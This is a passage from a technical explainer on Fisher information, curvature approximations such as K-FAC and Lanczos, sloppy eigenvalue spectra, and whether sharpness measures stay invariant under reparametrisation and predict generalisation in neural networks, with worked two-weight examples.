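The Gauss–Newton and Fisher matrices are equal when H = Σ. Martens shows that this holds whenever H doesn't depend on the true answer, which covers the squared error and the usual softmax loss. The equality fails for a network that outputs both the mean and the log-variance of a normal distribution. If both outputs are 0 and the true answer is 2, H has rows (1, 2) and (2, 2) and therefore a negative eigenvalue. Σ has rows (1, 0) and (0, ½) and, like every Fisher matrix, has no negative eigenvalues.

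The second part of the Hessian depends on the residuals, which are the gradients of the loss with respect to the outputs. It is zero when the network fits every example perfectly. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the gap between the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix in terms of the residuals and the smoothness of the outputs.

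Martens also states that the two matrices coincide in ReLU networks wherever the Hessian exists, because a ReLU has no curvature away from its kink. This overlooks products of weights from different layers. Take f = w₂[w₁x]₊ with both weights equal to 1, an input of 1 and a true answer of 0:

- The Gauss–Newton matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), with eigenvalues 2 and 0.
- The Hessian has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), with eigenvalues 3 and −1.

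The Fisher eigenvalue 0 and the Hessian eigenvalue −1 belong to the same direction, that of ReLU rescaling, which raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. A straight step of t in each weight along this direction leaves the fibre, which is the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and lowers the output from 1 to 1 − t². The Hessian includes this second-order change whenever the residual is non-zero. At a badly fitted point, it can therefore have non-zero curvature along a symmetry that leaves the function unchanged, while the Fisher matrix gives zero.

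### The empirical Fisher

The Fisher matrix averages over answers drawn from the network's own predictions. Many machine-learning papers use the labels in the training set instead, and call the result the empirical Fisher:

(1/N) × sum over examples n of gₙgₙᵀ, where gₙ = ∇ log p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

For the squared error, each example's term in the empirical Fisher equals r²∇f ∇fᵀ, where r is the residual on that example. Kunstner and colleagues point out that, as the network fits its data, the factor r² makes the empirical Fisher shrink towards zero while the true Fisher approaches the Hessian.

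The same factor can distort a ranking of weights. Suppose half of the examples depend only on w₁ and half only on w₂, and the output changes one for one with the relevant weight. The residuals are 0.01 on the examples that use w₁ and 1 on those that use w₂. The diagonal entries for w₁ and w₂ are both 0.5 in the Fisher matrix, but 0.00005 and 0.5 in the empirical Fisher, which makes w₂ look 10,000 times as important although the predictions are equally sensitive to both.

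Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher agrees with the Fisher only if the predicted probabilities match the true ones and there is enough data relative to the network's capacity. The empirical Fisher is often defended on the grounds that the two matrices agree when the model is a good fit, but high accuracy is not sufficient. In their logistic regression examples, the model with the correct form classified 73% of the cases correctly and models with the wrong form classified at least 85% correctly, but the empirical Fisher was badly wrong for the models with the wrong form, even at the minimum of the loss.

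Their criticism applies most directly to networks that fit the training set almost perfectly. It is probably weaker for a language model trained on more text than it can memorise, because the next word stays uncertain and the residuals don't vanish. If the model's probabilities are also well calibrated, the two matrices may be fairly close.

We can get an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher matrix by drawing one label for each input from the network's predictions. This takes the same amount of computation as using the training labels, so convenience is a weak reason to use them instead.

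Researchers use the term "empirical Fisher" for different matrices. Kunstner and colleagues note that statisticians often use it for a matrix computed from observed inputs and the model's own answers, which machine-learning researchers call the Fisher matrix. Sun and Nielsen use it for another matrix, the Hessian of the loss on the training labels. One can therefore compare results labelled "Fisher" only after checking whether the answers came from the model or the training labels.

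### How many directions can a dataset detect?

In practice, we average over N inputs from a dataset. Each input adds a matrix JᵀΣJ, whose rank cannot exceed the rank of Σ. For a softmax with m answers, that rank is m − 1, because raising all the scores together has no effect. Sun and Nielsen therefore obtain the bound

rank of I(w) ≤ N(m − 1)

This extends the limit of N directions given earlier for a network with one output. With 10,000 images and 10 classes, the rank is at most 90,000, and widening the network does not raise the bound.

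The bound on the rank is much less informative for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 10,000 inputs give a limit of about 500 million, more than the 124 million weights of the smallest GPT-2. The empirical Fisher's rank is at most N, or 10,000 in this case, because each example contributes a single gradient. An estimate that draws one answer per input has the same limit, so a zero eigenvalue in either matrix may only mean that we used too few examples.

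### Approximations for large networks

The full Fisher matrix for the smallest GPT-2 has about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries, which is too many to store in practice. Researchers therefore approximate the matrix or work with it indirectly.

The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which holds the average squared gradient for each weight. This is enough to predict the effect of slightly changing one weight on its own, but it discards all information about how weights compensate for one another. In the network w₂[w₁x]₊, with both weights and the input equal to 1, both diagonal entries are 1. The diagonal approximation implies that every direction matters equally, although the true eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Quinn and colleagues make the same point about scientific models, where many parameters can control a single mechanism. The predictions are sensitive to each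 parameter, but we can still change several together without any effect.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, keeps many of the interactions within a layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input activations a by a weight matrix W. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the result Wa. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is then gᵢaⱼ. The Fisher entry for this weight and the one in row k and column l is E[gᵢg_k aⱼa_l], and K-FAC replaces it with

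E[gᵢg_k] × E[aⱼa_l]

We can approximate a layer's part of the Fisher matrix by the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the gradients and one for the activations. The Kronecker product multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. We then store only the two small matrices instead of the enormous one. The eigenvalues of the Kronecker product are all the products of an eigenvalue of one small matrix with an eigenvalue of the other.

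*Scalable and Practical Natural Gradient for Large-Scale Deep Learning* (2020) explains that the replacement amounts to assuming that the activations and gradients are statistically independent. In an extreme case, a = 2 and g = 0 on half of the inputs, and a = 0 and g = 2 on the other half. The true Fisher value is zero because either a or g is always zero, but K-FAC multiplies the averages of a² and g², which are both 2, and gives 4. Less extreme errors of this kind seem likely wherever different parts of a network specialise in different inputs.

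K-FAC also drops the interactions between layers, but the symmetries described earlier change one weight matrix and compensate in another. In the network w₂[w₁x]₊, each weight is its own layer, so K-FAC drops the off-diagonal entries and the zero eigenvalue disappears. An approximation that treats each weight matrix separately tends to hide the exact symmetries between matrices.

Transformers apply the same weights at every word position, which complicates the calculation. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions of K-FAC for shared weights. Each is exact for deep linear networks in the setting it is designed for, and the two performed similarly in training a vision transformer and a graph neural network. But training performance is a limited test for our purposes, because an approximation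 can speed up training even if it gets individual eigenvectors wrong.

Lanczos methods estimate the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues by multiplying the matrix by vectors, without ever building it. Martens shows how to compute each product in three steps. A modified forward pass computes Jv, a small calculation multiplies the result by Σ, and an ordinary backward pass multiplies that by Jᵀ. Starting from a random vector, the Lanczos algorithm repeats this multiplication and makes each new vector perpendicular to the previous ones. After k steps, it produces a k × k matrix whose largest eigenvalues closely approximate those of the Fisher matrix. Repeating the process from several random vectors gives an estimate of the overall distribution of eigenvalues.

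Lanczos methods keep the interactions between layers, but they cannot reliably separate tiny eigenvalues from zero. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is accurate to about seven digits, so if the largest eigenvalue is 1,000, eigenvalues below roughly 0.0001 cannot be distinguished from rounding error.

| Method | Numbers stored for a layer of 768 × 3,072 weights | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| All interactions within the layer | 5.6 trillion | interactions with other layers |
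| Diagonal | 2.4 million | all interactions between weights |
| K-FAC | 10 million | interactions with other layers, and the link between activations and gradients |
| Lanczos with 100 stored vectors | 236 million | the distinction between tiny and zero eigenvalues |

### What the eigenvalues look like

Most eigenvalues of a typical network's Fisher matrix are close to zero, and a few are very large. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, derived this pattern for wide networks with random weights. They note that researchers had observed it for decades without a theoretical explanation.

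A rough calculation for a fully connected ReLU network shows why width produces such a spread. The network has one output and M neurons in each hidden layer, and is initialised so that the activations do not grow with M. The derivative of the output with respect to an output weight is the activation that weight multiplies, so the M output weights contribute about M to the sum of squared derivatives. The other layers contribute similar amounts. Averaged over inputs, this sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues. There is one eigenvalue per weight, and there are about M² weights between two hidden layers, so the average eigenvalue is about M/M² = 1/M.

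The largest eigenvalue is much bigger than the average. ReLU activations are never negative, so the gradients for different inputs have a large part in common. The largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average gradient, which is about M. At a width of M = 1,000, and ignoring constant factors, the average eigenvalue is about 0.001 and the largest is about 1,000.

This calculation also suggests that moving the weights along the top direction, which follows the average gradient, shifts the output on most inputs at once. A very large eigenvalue may therefore reflect this general shift rather than a mechanism of particular interest.

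*Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019), a follow-up on wide fully connected networks, derives basic statistics such as these but not the full eigenvalue distribution. The theory also assumes random weights, which trained networks no longer have, so the evidence for trained networks comes from measurements. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies from 2017 and 2018 in which the great majority of Hessian and Fisher eigenvalues were vanishingly small.

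Continuous symmetries, singular points, small datasets and weak sensitivity can all contribute to the number of Fisher information eigenvalues near zero. In the smallest GPT-2, the free changes of basis in the attention heads account for only about 1% of the dimensions of weight space. If most of the model's eigenvalues are close to zero, these symmetries cannot be the main reason.

### Sloppy models and the hyperribbon

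In many scientific models, the eigenvalues of the Fisher information are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude, so each successive direction matters less by about the same factor. Researchers call these models sloppy. They also call the many directions that barely affect the predictions sloppy, and the few that strongly affect them stiff.

A standard example in Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, is a sum of decaying exponentials. With two terms, the model is

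y(t) = exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t)

Suppose we measure y at times 1, 2 and 3 with noise of variance 1, and the true decay rates are 1 and 2. The Fisher information matrix for the three measurements has eigenvalues of about 0.247 and 0.0035. The Fisher information is therefore about 70 times larger along the stiff direction than along the sloppy one, because we can raise one rate and lower the other with little effect on y.

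All three kinds of looseness occur in this small model. Swapping the two rates is an exact symmetry. If the rates are equal, their derivatives coincide and the Fisher matrix loses rank, which is a singular degeneracy. At rates 1 and 2, the matrix is invertible, but the model is insensitive to changes in one direction.

Transtrum and colleagues report the same pattern in seventeen models from systems biology. Such models can predict well even when their individual parameters are almost unknown, as long as the new predictions depend on the same stiff combinations of parameters as the data. The existing data help little with predictions that depend on a sloppy combination.

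Sloppiness also appears in the space of predictions. If we fix the measurement times and vary the parameters over all their allowed values, the predictions trace out a surface called the model manifold. In a sloppy model, each width of this surface is smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor, so the surface is shaped like a ribbon, which is longer than it is wide and wider than it is thick. In many dimensions, this shape is called a hyperribbon.

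For models with smooth predictions, the shape of the set of possible predictions follows from approximation theory. Suppose the prediction is a power series in an input x between −1 and 1, and the coefficient of xᵏ is at most a constant times 2⁻ᵏ in absolute value. The constant term can then vary about a thousand times as much as the coefficient of x¹⁰. Varying the parameters can therefore change the prediction's overall level and slope considerably, but hardly affects its fine detail.

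### Why are neural networks sloppy?

Smoothness cannot fully explain sloppiness in deep networks, because large networks can fit almost anything, including random labels. Mao and colleagues argue that the set of all predictions a deep network could make is therefore not a thin ribbon. The predictions networks make during training are much more restricted.

Their evidence comes from networks with many different designs and training methods, ranging from 0.6 million to 50 million weights. All were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The researchers recorded each network's predictions during training and placed them on a map that preserved the distances between them as well as possible. By their measure, two dimensions preserved 71% of the structure of these distances, and 50 dimensions preserved 98%. Linear models trained on the same images followed similar paths,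 though they fit the data less well.

Because of this resemblance, Mao and colleagues analysed the linear case exactly. For a linear model f = w·x, the Fisher matrix is the input correlation matrix, E[xxᵀ]. If the correlations decay geometrically, that alone makes the model sloppy. Mao and colleagues find such decay in images, text and sound.

The same eigenvalues also determine how fast training reduces the error in each direction. With a learning rate α, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along the i-th eigenvector by 1 − αλᵢ. If α = 0.5 and the eigenvalues are 1, e^(−0.5), e^(−1) and so on, the error along the first eigenvector halves at every step. The error along the tenth takes about 124 steps to halve, and the error along the twentieth takes about 18,500. After a thousand steps, training has nearly eliminated the errors in the first few directions but reduced the error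 in the twentieth by only about 4%.

In this analysis, the decay of the input correlations, the number of training steps, and the size of the true weights relative to the random initial weights determine the dimension of the ribbon. Longer training lets the predictions spread into more directions, and larger initial weights make different training runs start farther apart. When the true weights are at least about nine times as large as the initial ones, there is a range of conditions in which fewer than three dimensions capture 95% of the variation.

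The proofs cover linear models and kernel machines, which make predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The extension to deep networks relies on the similar training paths and on an earlier finding that their Fisher and Hessian spectra closely follow the input correlations. Mao and colleagues also show that a kernel machine can be sloppy when its inputs are not, so geometric decay in the inputs is not the only possible cause of sloppiness.

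If this account is right, many sloppy directions in a network result more from the data than from the network's design. For example, weights attached to a pixel that is nearly always black have almost no effect on the predictions, so their Fisher values are tiny. The same weights could matter a great deal on images where that pixel varies.

### Counting the weights that matter

It is tempting to summarise the spectrum as a single number of effective parameters. The physicist David MacKay used such a count in his work on Bayesian neural networks in the early 1990s. Suppose that before seeing any data we expect each weight to be near zero, with variance τ². Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, this prior expectation contributes information 1/τ², and N observations contribute Nμ. The data's share of the total is

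Nμ / (Nμ + 1/τ²) = sμ / (1 + sμ), with s = Nτ²

MacKay's effective number of parameters is the sum of these shares over all eigenvalues. A direction contributes nearly 1 to the sum if the data determine it and nearly 0 if the prior does.

The result depends on the scale s. For a model with eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01, the count is:

| Scale s | Share for μ = 100 | Share for μ = 1 | Share for μ = 0.01 | Effective number |
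|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 2.9 |

Each hundredfold increase in s adds roughly one parameter to the count. In a sloppy spectrum, this pattern continues over many orders of magnitude, so the count keeps rising with the logarithm of the amount of data, and no particular value is the natural one. A wide gap in the spectrum instead keeps the count nearly constant over a range of s. With eigenvalues of 100, 100 and 0.00000001, the count is about 2 for every s between 1 and 10,000.

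Sun and Nielsen avoid choosing a scale by defining the local dimensionality of a network as the rank of its Fisher matrix. Every positive eigenvalue counts as 1, however small, so the example in the table has a local dimensionality of 3. MacKay's count also approaches 3 as s grows without limit.

The rank of the Fisher information matrix doesn't depend on a prior or on the choice of coordinates for the weights. But it counts every direction with a first-order effect, even if the effect is too small to detect with a realistic amount of data. It can also miss higher-order effects, as at the origin of the two-weight network.

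Computing the rank still requires a threshold because of rounding errors. Sun and Nielsen therefore also define the ε-rank, the number of eigenvalues no smaller than ε. In the example, it is 2 for ε = 0.1 and 3 for ε = 0.001. Unlike the exact rank, the ε-rank can change when we rewrite the same network in different coordinates.

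## Do curvature measures change when the same network is written with different weights?

A trained network generalises well if it does nearly as well on new examples as on its training examples. Researchers have long hoped to predict this from the curvature of the loss around a minimum, which is a weight setting whose loss is no higher than at any nearby setting. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly around it and sharp if it rises quickly, and a measure of this steepness is called sharpness. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that flat minima generalise better because their weights can be stored imprecisely without raising the loss, so the network takes less information to describe.

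Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, argued that rescaling a ReLU network can change its sharpness without changing its function. They examined several definitions of sharpness then in use, including the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and the largest rise in the loss within a ball of fixed radius.

### One function with a trace of 2 or 100

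With positive weights and inputs, the network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x behaves like the ReLU network w₂[w₁x]₊. If the inputs have a mean square of 1 and the target output is x, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² up to a constant, so every setting with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum. The Hessian at these minima has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²). One eigenvalue is zero, along the fibre w₁w₂ = 1, and the other is the trace, w₁² + w₂².

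The trace is 2 at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), though both settings compute the same function. The ball-based definition has the same problem. A step of 0.1 from (10, 0.1) can take w₂ to zero and raise the loss to 0.5, while no step of that size from (1, 1) raises it above about 0.011.

Dinh and colleagues prove that if a minimum of a ReLU network has a non-zero Hessian, there are other minima that compute the same function and whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is as large as we like. But rescaling cannot make the trace of the Hessian arbitrarily small. In the example, the trace never falls below 2, its value when the two weights are equal.

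Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. This measure fails in a different way. It makes every minimum equally flat, because the region extends along the fibre and has infinite volume. In the example, the loss is below 0.005 everywhere between the curves w₁w₂ = 0.9 and w₁w₂ = 1.1, and the area between these curves is infinite.

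Sharp copies exist, but training may not reach them. In this example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant. Training from (0.1, 0.1) therefore ends at (1, 1), with a trace of 2, while training from (3, 0.1) ends with a trace of about 9.2. Both runs produce the same function, so the difference in sharpness comes only from where training started.

The Fisher matrix also depends on how the weights are scaled. The gradient of f with respect to the weights is (w₂x, w₁x), so at these minima the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian and its trace changes in the same way. More generally, suppose a rescaling turns the weights w into Tw, where T is an invertible diagonal matrix. A step δ becomes Tδ, and the Fisher matrix I(w) becomes T⁻¹ I(w) T⁻¹. The step's length √(δᵀ I(w) δ) stays the same because the factors of T cancel, and the matrix's rank stays the same because T is invertible,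 but its eigenvalues and trace generally change.

| Quantity | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian or Fisher matrix | 2 | 100.01 |
| Diagonal Fisher entries for w₁ and w₂ | 1 and 1 | 0.01 and 100 |
| Rank of the Fisher matrix | 1 | 1 |
| KL divergence after raising w₁ by 10% | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Some methods use the diagonal entries to rank weights by importance. At (10, 0.1), these entries make w₂ look 10,000 times as important as w₁, but raising either weight by 10% has the same effect on the output.

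### Moving along the fibre and renaming the coordinates

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes symmetries from changes of coordinates, which are easy to confuse. A symmetry moves the network to another point in the same weight space, as rescaling does when it takes (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). A change of coordinates describes the same point with different numbers.

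For example, if we describe the two-weight network by the logarithms of its weights, the Hessian at every minimum has all four entries equal to 1 and a trace of 2. The trace at (10, 0.1) therefore falls from 100.01 to 2, although the network is the same. Curvature can change this way even in a model with no symmetries. If f(x) = wx and we write w = 100v, the second derivative of the loss rises from 1 to 10,000.

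Kristiadi and colleagues solve the coordinate problem by keeping track of the metric, the rule that assigns lengths to small steps. If the matrix G represents the metric and H is now the Hessian, the trace, determinant and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H at a minimum are the same in all coordinates. For example, if we use ordinary distance in the original weights, G is the identity matrix in those coordinates. In logarithmic coordinates, the same metric becomes a diagonal matrix with entries w₁² and w₂². The trace of G⁻¹H is then 1/w₁² + 1/w₂², which is 100.01 at (10, 0.1), just as in the original coordinates.

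However, sharpness is still 2 at (1, 1). Treating coordinates consistently does not make sharpness constant along a fibre. That requires a metric that respects the symmetry, so that corresponding steps from (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same length. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries to future work.

### Measuring sharpness relative to the weights

The simplest metric of this kind measures each weight's change as a fraction of the weight. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, is based on this idea. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, define an average version as the expected rise in the loss when we add noise with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ| to each weight wᵢ. For small ρ, it is approximately

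(ρ²/2) × sum over weights of wᵢ² Hᵢᵢ

In the example, the sum is w₁²w₂² + w₂²w₁² = 2 at every minimum. A worst-case version measures the largest rise in the loss when the relative changes δᵢ/wᵢ stay within a fixed radius.

Adaptive sharpness is invariant when a symmetry multiplies each weight by a positive number, but not generally under the changes of basis in attention heads, which also mix weights. For example, consider a toy head of width two, f(x) = (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂)x, with the same inputs and target as before. With q = k = (1, 0), the sum in the formula is 2. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives q = k = (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the function unchanged, but the sum falls to 1. The ordinary Hessian trace is 2 in both cases, so adaptive sharpness fixes the rescaling problem but loses the ordinary trace's invariance to rotation.

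Petzka and colleagues proposed relative flatness, also in 2021, which works on one layer at a time. Let w_s be the incoming weights of neuron s, and let H_st be the block of the Hessian that pairs the weights of neuron s with those of neuron t. Relative flatness is

sum over s and t of (w_s · w_t) × trace(H_st)

Any invertible change of basis in the layer's pre-activations leaves relative flatness unchanged if the next step in the network undoes it. But unevenly rescaling the neurons that feed the layer can change relative flatness. For example, if two neurons both output x and the next layer averages them, relative flatness is 1. Multiplying the first neuron's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises relative flatness to about 25.5. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) also warns that rescaling individual neurons can still change flatness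 measures.

### Treating a whole fibre as one point

A more general fix is to treat all weight settings connected by a chosen set of symmetries as one point and measure sharpness in the resulting quotient space. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) do this for transformers in *Hide & Seek*. They argue that earlier sharpness measures correlated poorly with generalisation in transformers because they did not account for the symmetries of attention.

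In the two-weight example, the quotient has a single coordinate, p = w₁w₂, and the loss is ½(p − 1)². Its second derivative is 1, whichever weights produced p. But we still need a metric on the quotient to compare different functions. Suppose one task has loss ½(p − 1)² and another has loss ½(p − 2)². If we measure absolute changes in p, both minima have a sharpness of 1. If we measure relative changes, the sharpness is 1 at p = 1 and 4 at p = 2. Both measures are constant along each fibre, but the second minimum is sharper only under the relative measure.

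Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, fixes a metric on the quotient and defines flatness there as the trace of G⁻¹H. The theory covers single-output networks that fit every training example exactly under squared error. For these networks, the trace equals the average squared length of the output's gradient on the quotient.

Miyagawa then links this trace to training by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each weight update from a random batch of B examples. If one update near the minimum does not, on average, increase the squared distance from it, then the trace is at most 2B/η, where η is the learning rate. For example, a batch of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1 give a limit of 100. Further theorems show that a small trace limits how strongly the output responds to changes in the training inputs. Under additional assumptions about how well the training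 data cover the input distribution, this bounds the test error.

The accompanying experiment trains a ReLU network with 10 hidden neurons on 25 examples. Of the 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size, 11 meet the stability condition, and all 11 satisfy the bound. This checks the calculation but does not test whether the trace predicts generalisation.

### What if the Fisher matrix has no inverse?

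The Fisher matrix looks like an ideal choice for G, because the lengths it assigns depend only on the predictions. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define Riemannian sharpness as

trace(I(w)⁻¹H)

Rescaling the weights multiplies the entries of the Hessian at a minimum and of the Fisher matrix by the same factors, which cancel in this formula. Ahmed and colleagues present this as an answer to Dinh and colleagues.

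Their theory assumes that the Fisher matrix is positive definite, but a continuous symmetry always gives it a zero eigenvalue. The matrix therefore has no inverse in the networks that motivated the objection. Kristiadi and colleagues had already ruled it out as a metric for overparametrised networks because it is singular.

We could instead use the pseudoinverse, which inverts only the non-zero eigenvalues, but the result no longer measures curvature when a network fits its data perfectly under squared error. The Hessian then equals the Fisher matrix, so the trace of the product is the matrix's rank. This is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so it is invariant, but it would still be 1 if larger inputs made the loss a thousand times as steep in the non-zero direction.

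Researchers usually add a small constant λ to the diagonal before inverting, which is called damping. If the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix and has eigenvalues μ, the damped measure is the sum of μ/(μ + λ), which is MacKay's effective number of parameters with s = 1/λ. Damping also breaks the invariance. With λ = 1, the sum is 0.67 at (1, 1) and 0.99 at (10, 0.1).

Ahmed and colleagues use damping and a diagonal approximation in their experiments. They acknowledge that the result is only approximately invariant and attribute this to the diagonal approximation. For rescaling alone, though, the exact diagonal without damping would give an invariant result, because the Hessian and Fisher entries for each weight change by the same factor.

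*Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* instead uses ordinary distance between weights to resolve the Fisher metric's degeneracy along symmetry directions. This distance stays the same when we rotate an attention head's basis but not when we stretch it, so a measure that relies on it may not be constant along the whole fibre.

### Do the repaired measures predict generalisation?

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on several large groups of trained networks. They ranked the networks by sharpness and by test error, then compared the two rankings using a correlation that is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of networks and −1 if they disagree on every pair. If flatter networks generalise better, the correlation should be positive.

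- **Image transformers trained from scratch.** Across 56 models trained on the ImageNet photo collection, test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation was close to zero or negative.
- **Fine-tuned CLIP models.** CLIP is a model pretrained on images and captions. Among 72 versions, sharpness did not identify the best ones on ImageNet, and sharper models did better on several sets of unusual images, such as sketches.
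- **Fine-tuned BERT models.** The researchers compared 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds. The correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

They also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 image transformers on CIFAR-10, keeping only those with at most 1% training error. Among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), flatter ones generalised better. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the output scores. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68. Sharpness correlated more consistently with the learning rate than with test error.

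Da Silva and colleagues' argument about attention may explain some of the transformer results, but it can't explain the failure across convolutional networks, which have no attention heads. Adaptive sharpness already accounts for those networks' main rescaling symmetries.

The experiments by Ahmed and colleagues are smaller. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their damped measure rose from 388 to 71,656 as the batch size went from 32 to 512, and accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.7%. On CIFAR-10 the pattern was less clear:

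| Batch size | Learning rate | Damped Riemannian sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.01 | 128,412 | 77.3% |
| 128 | 0.01 | 386,247 | 80.3% |
| 512 | 0.01 | 802,797 | 76.6% |
| 128 | 0.1 | 95,287 | 60.9% |

The flattest network in the table was the least accurate by a wide margin. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that training had not properly converged in the runs with small batches or a high learning rate. They may well be right, but then low curvature is informative only once we know that training has converged.

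The paper's MNIST results also don't show an advantage over the ordinary Hessian trace. At batch sizes of 128 and 512, the traces were 24.6 and 143.7, and the damped measure was about 500 times the trace in both cases, so the two measures rank these networks the same way. As printed, the paper's generalisation bound becomes tighter as sharpness increases, which is the opposite of the relationship described in the text. The bound also divides by the smallest Fisher eigenvalue, so it is infinite when the Fisher matrix is singular.

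### Why an invariant measure can still fail

A measure that is constant along every fibre may still rank different functions badly. Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model whose coefficients are βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, equivalent to many copies of the two-weight example side by side. One rescaling-invariant version of average sharpness gives the sum of |βᵢ|, and another gives the sum of βᵢ². For β = (1, 0) and β = (0.6, 0.6), the first version gives 1 and 1.2, so it ranks (1, 0) as flatter. The second gives 1 and 0.72, so it ranks (0.6, 0.6) as flatter. The first is a better guide if the true coefficients are mostly zero, so the right choice depends on the data. In an experiment with 200 such models and mostly zero coefficients, the first version had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss.

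*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) finds similar variety in two-layer ReLU networks. It proves that flatness implies generalisation in some settings. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness may or may not avoid them.

Once a classifier labels every training example correctly, multiplying its output scores by a large number pushes the probability of each correct class towards one, and both the loss and its curvature shrink towards zero. The network then looks flatter, although its classifications are the same. Because the rescaling changes the probabilities, it is not a symmetry, so it still affects measures that are invariant to every symmetry. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also ran their tests with normalised scores, but sharpness still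 did not predict generalisation reliably.

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, question the original intuition. Flat minima are safer if the test loss is a sideways shift of the training loss, but there is no general reason to expect the two to differ in this way. They argue that sharpness instead limits how strongly a network responds to small changes in its input. For a network whose first layer has weights W, they use the inequality

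‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) × ‖∇_W f‖

At a perfect fit under squared error, the Hessian trace is the average squared gradient of the network's output with respect to all the weights, so a small trace limits the right-hand side of the bound, which also depends on ‖W‖. In the two-weight example, the right-hand side is (w₁/x) × w₂x = 1 at every minimum. The factor w₁ exactly cancels the effect of rescaling on the gradient, so the trace alone would be misleading.

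### Which comparisons make sense?

Within one network, raw Fisher or Hessian values describe the effect of equal absolute changes to the weights, so they are the right comparison when the changes really are equal. For instance, rounding every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.25 leaves (1, 1) unchanged but turns (10, 0.1) into (10, 0), which destroys the function. The network at (10, 0.1) is therefore more fragile under rounding, although it computes the same function as the network at (1, 1). But raw values can mislead about which component contributes more to the function, even within one network, because each neuron may have a different scale. It is better to compare changes that have the same meaning for each component, such as reducing its output by 10%.

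We need to normalise checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training) in the same way before comparing their traces or eigenvalues. For a ReLU neuron, we could make its incoming and outgoing weights equal in length, which turns (10, 0.1) into (1, 1). We should state which normalisation we use, because it affects the result. Suppose two minima of the two-weight network have w₁w₂ = 1 and w₁w₂ = 4. Their traces are 2 and 8 if we balance the weights, but 2 and 17 if we set w₁ = 1. For attention heads, we need to fix the basis as well as the scale.

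Without a normalisation, we should compare only invariant quantities. These include the exact rank of the Fisher matrix, the KL divergence between two checkpoints' predictions on the same inputs, and the learning coefficient, which does not change under smooth invertible changes of coordinates. We can also compare one direction's Fisher values on two datasets, at the same weights. Rescaling the network and transforming the direction to match leaves both values unchanged, and changing the direction's length multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio does not depend on which equivalent weights we use.

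## Where do the classical large-sample theorems fail, and what replaces them?

The learning coefficient comes from a theory that Sumio Watanabe developed to replace several classical theorems of statistics. Those theorems describe how a fitted model behaves as the number of observations n grows. Statisticians use them to estimate how far the fitted weights are likely to be from the true ones, to judge whether the data justify an extra weight, and to choose among models. Neural networks don't satisfy the theorems' conditions.

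### The approximation behind the classical theorems

Suppose n independent observations come from the model itself, with true weights w₀. If we move a small step δ away from w₀, the log-likelihood of the data changes by about

√n δᵀZ − ½n δᵀIδ

Here I is the Fisher matrix at w₀, and Z is random noise that is approximately normal with covariance I. Five standard results follow from this expression:

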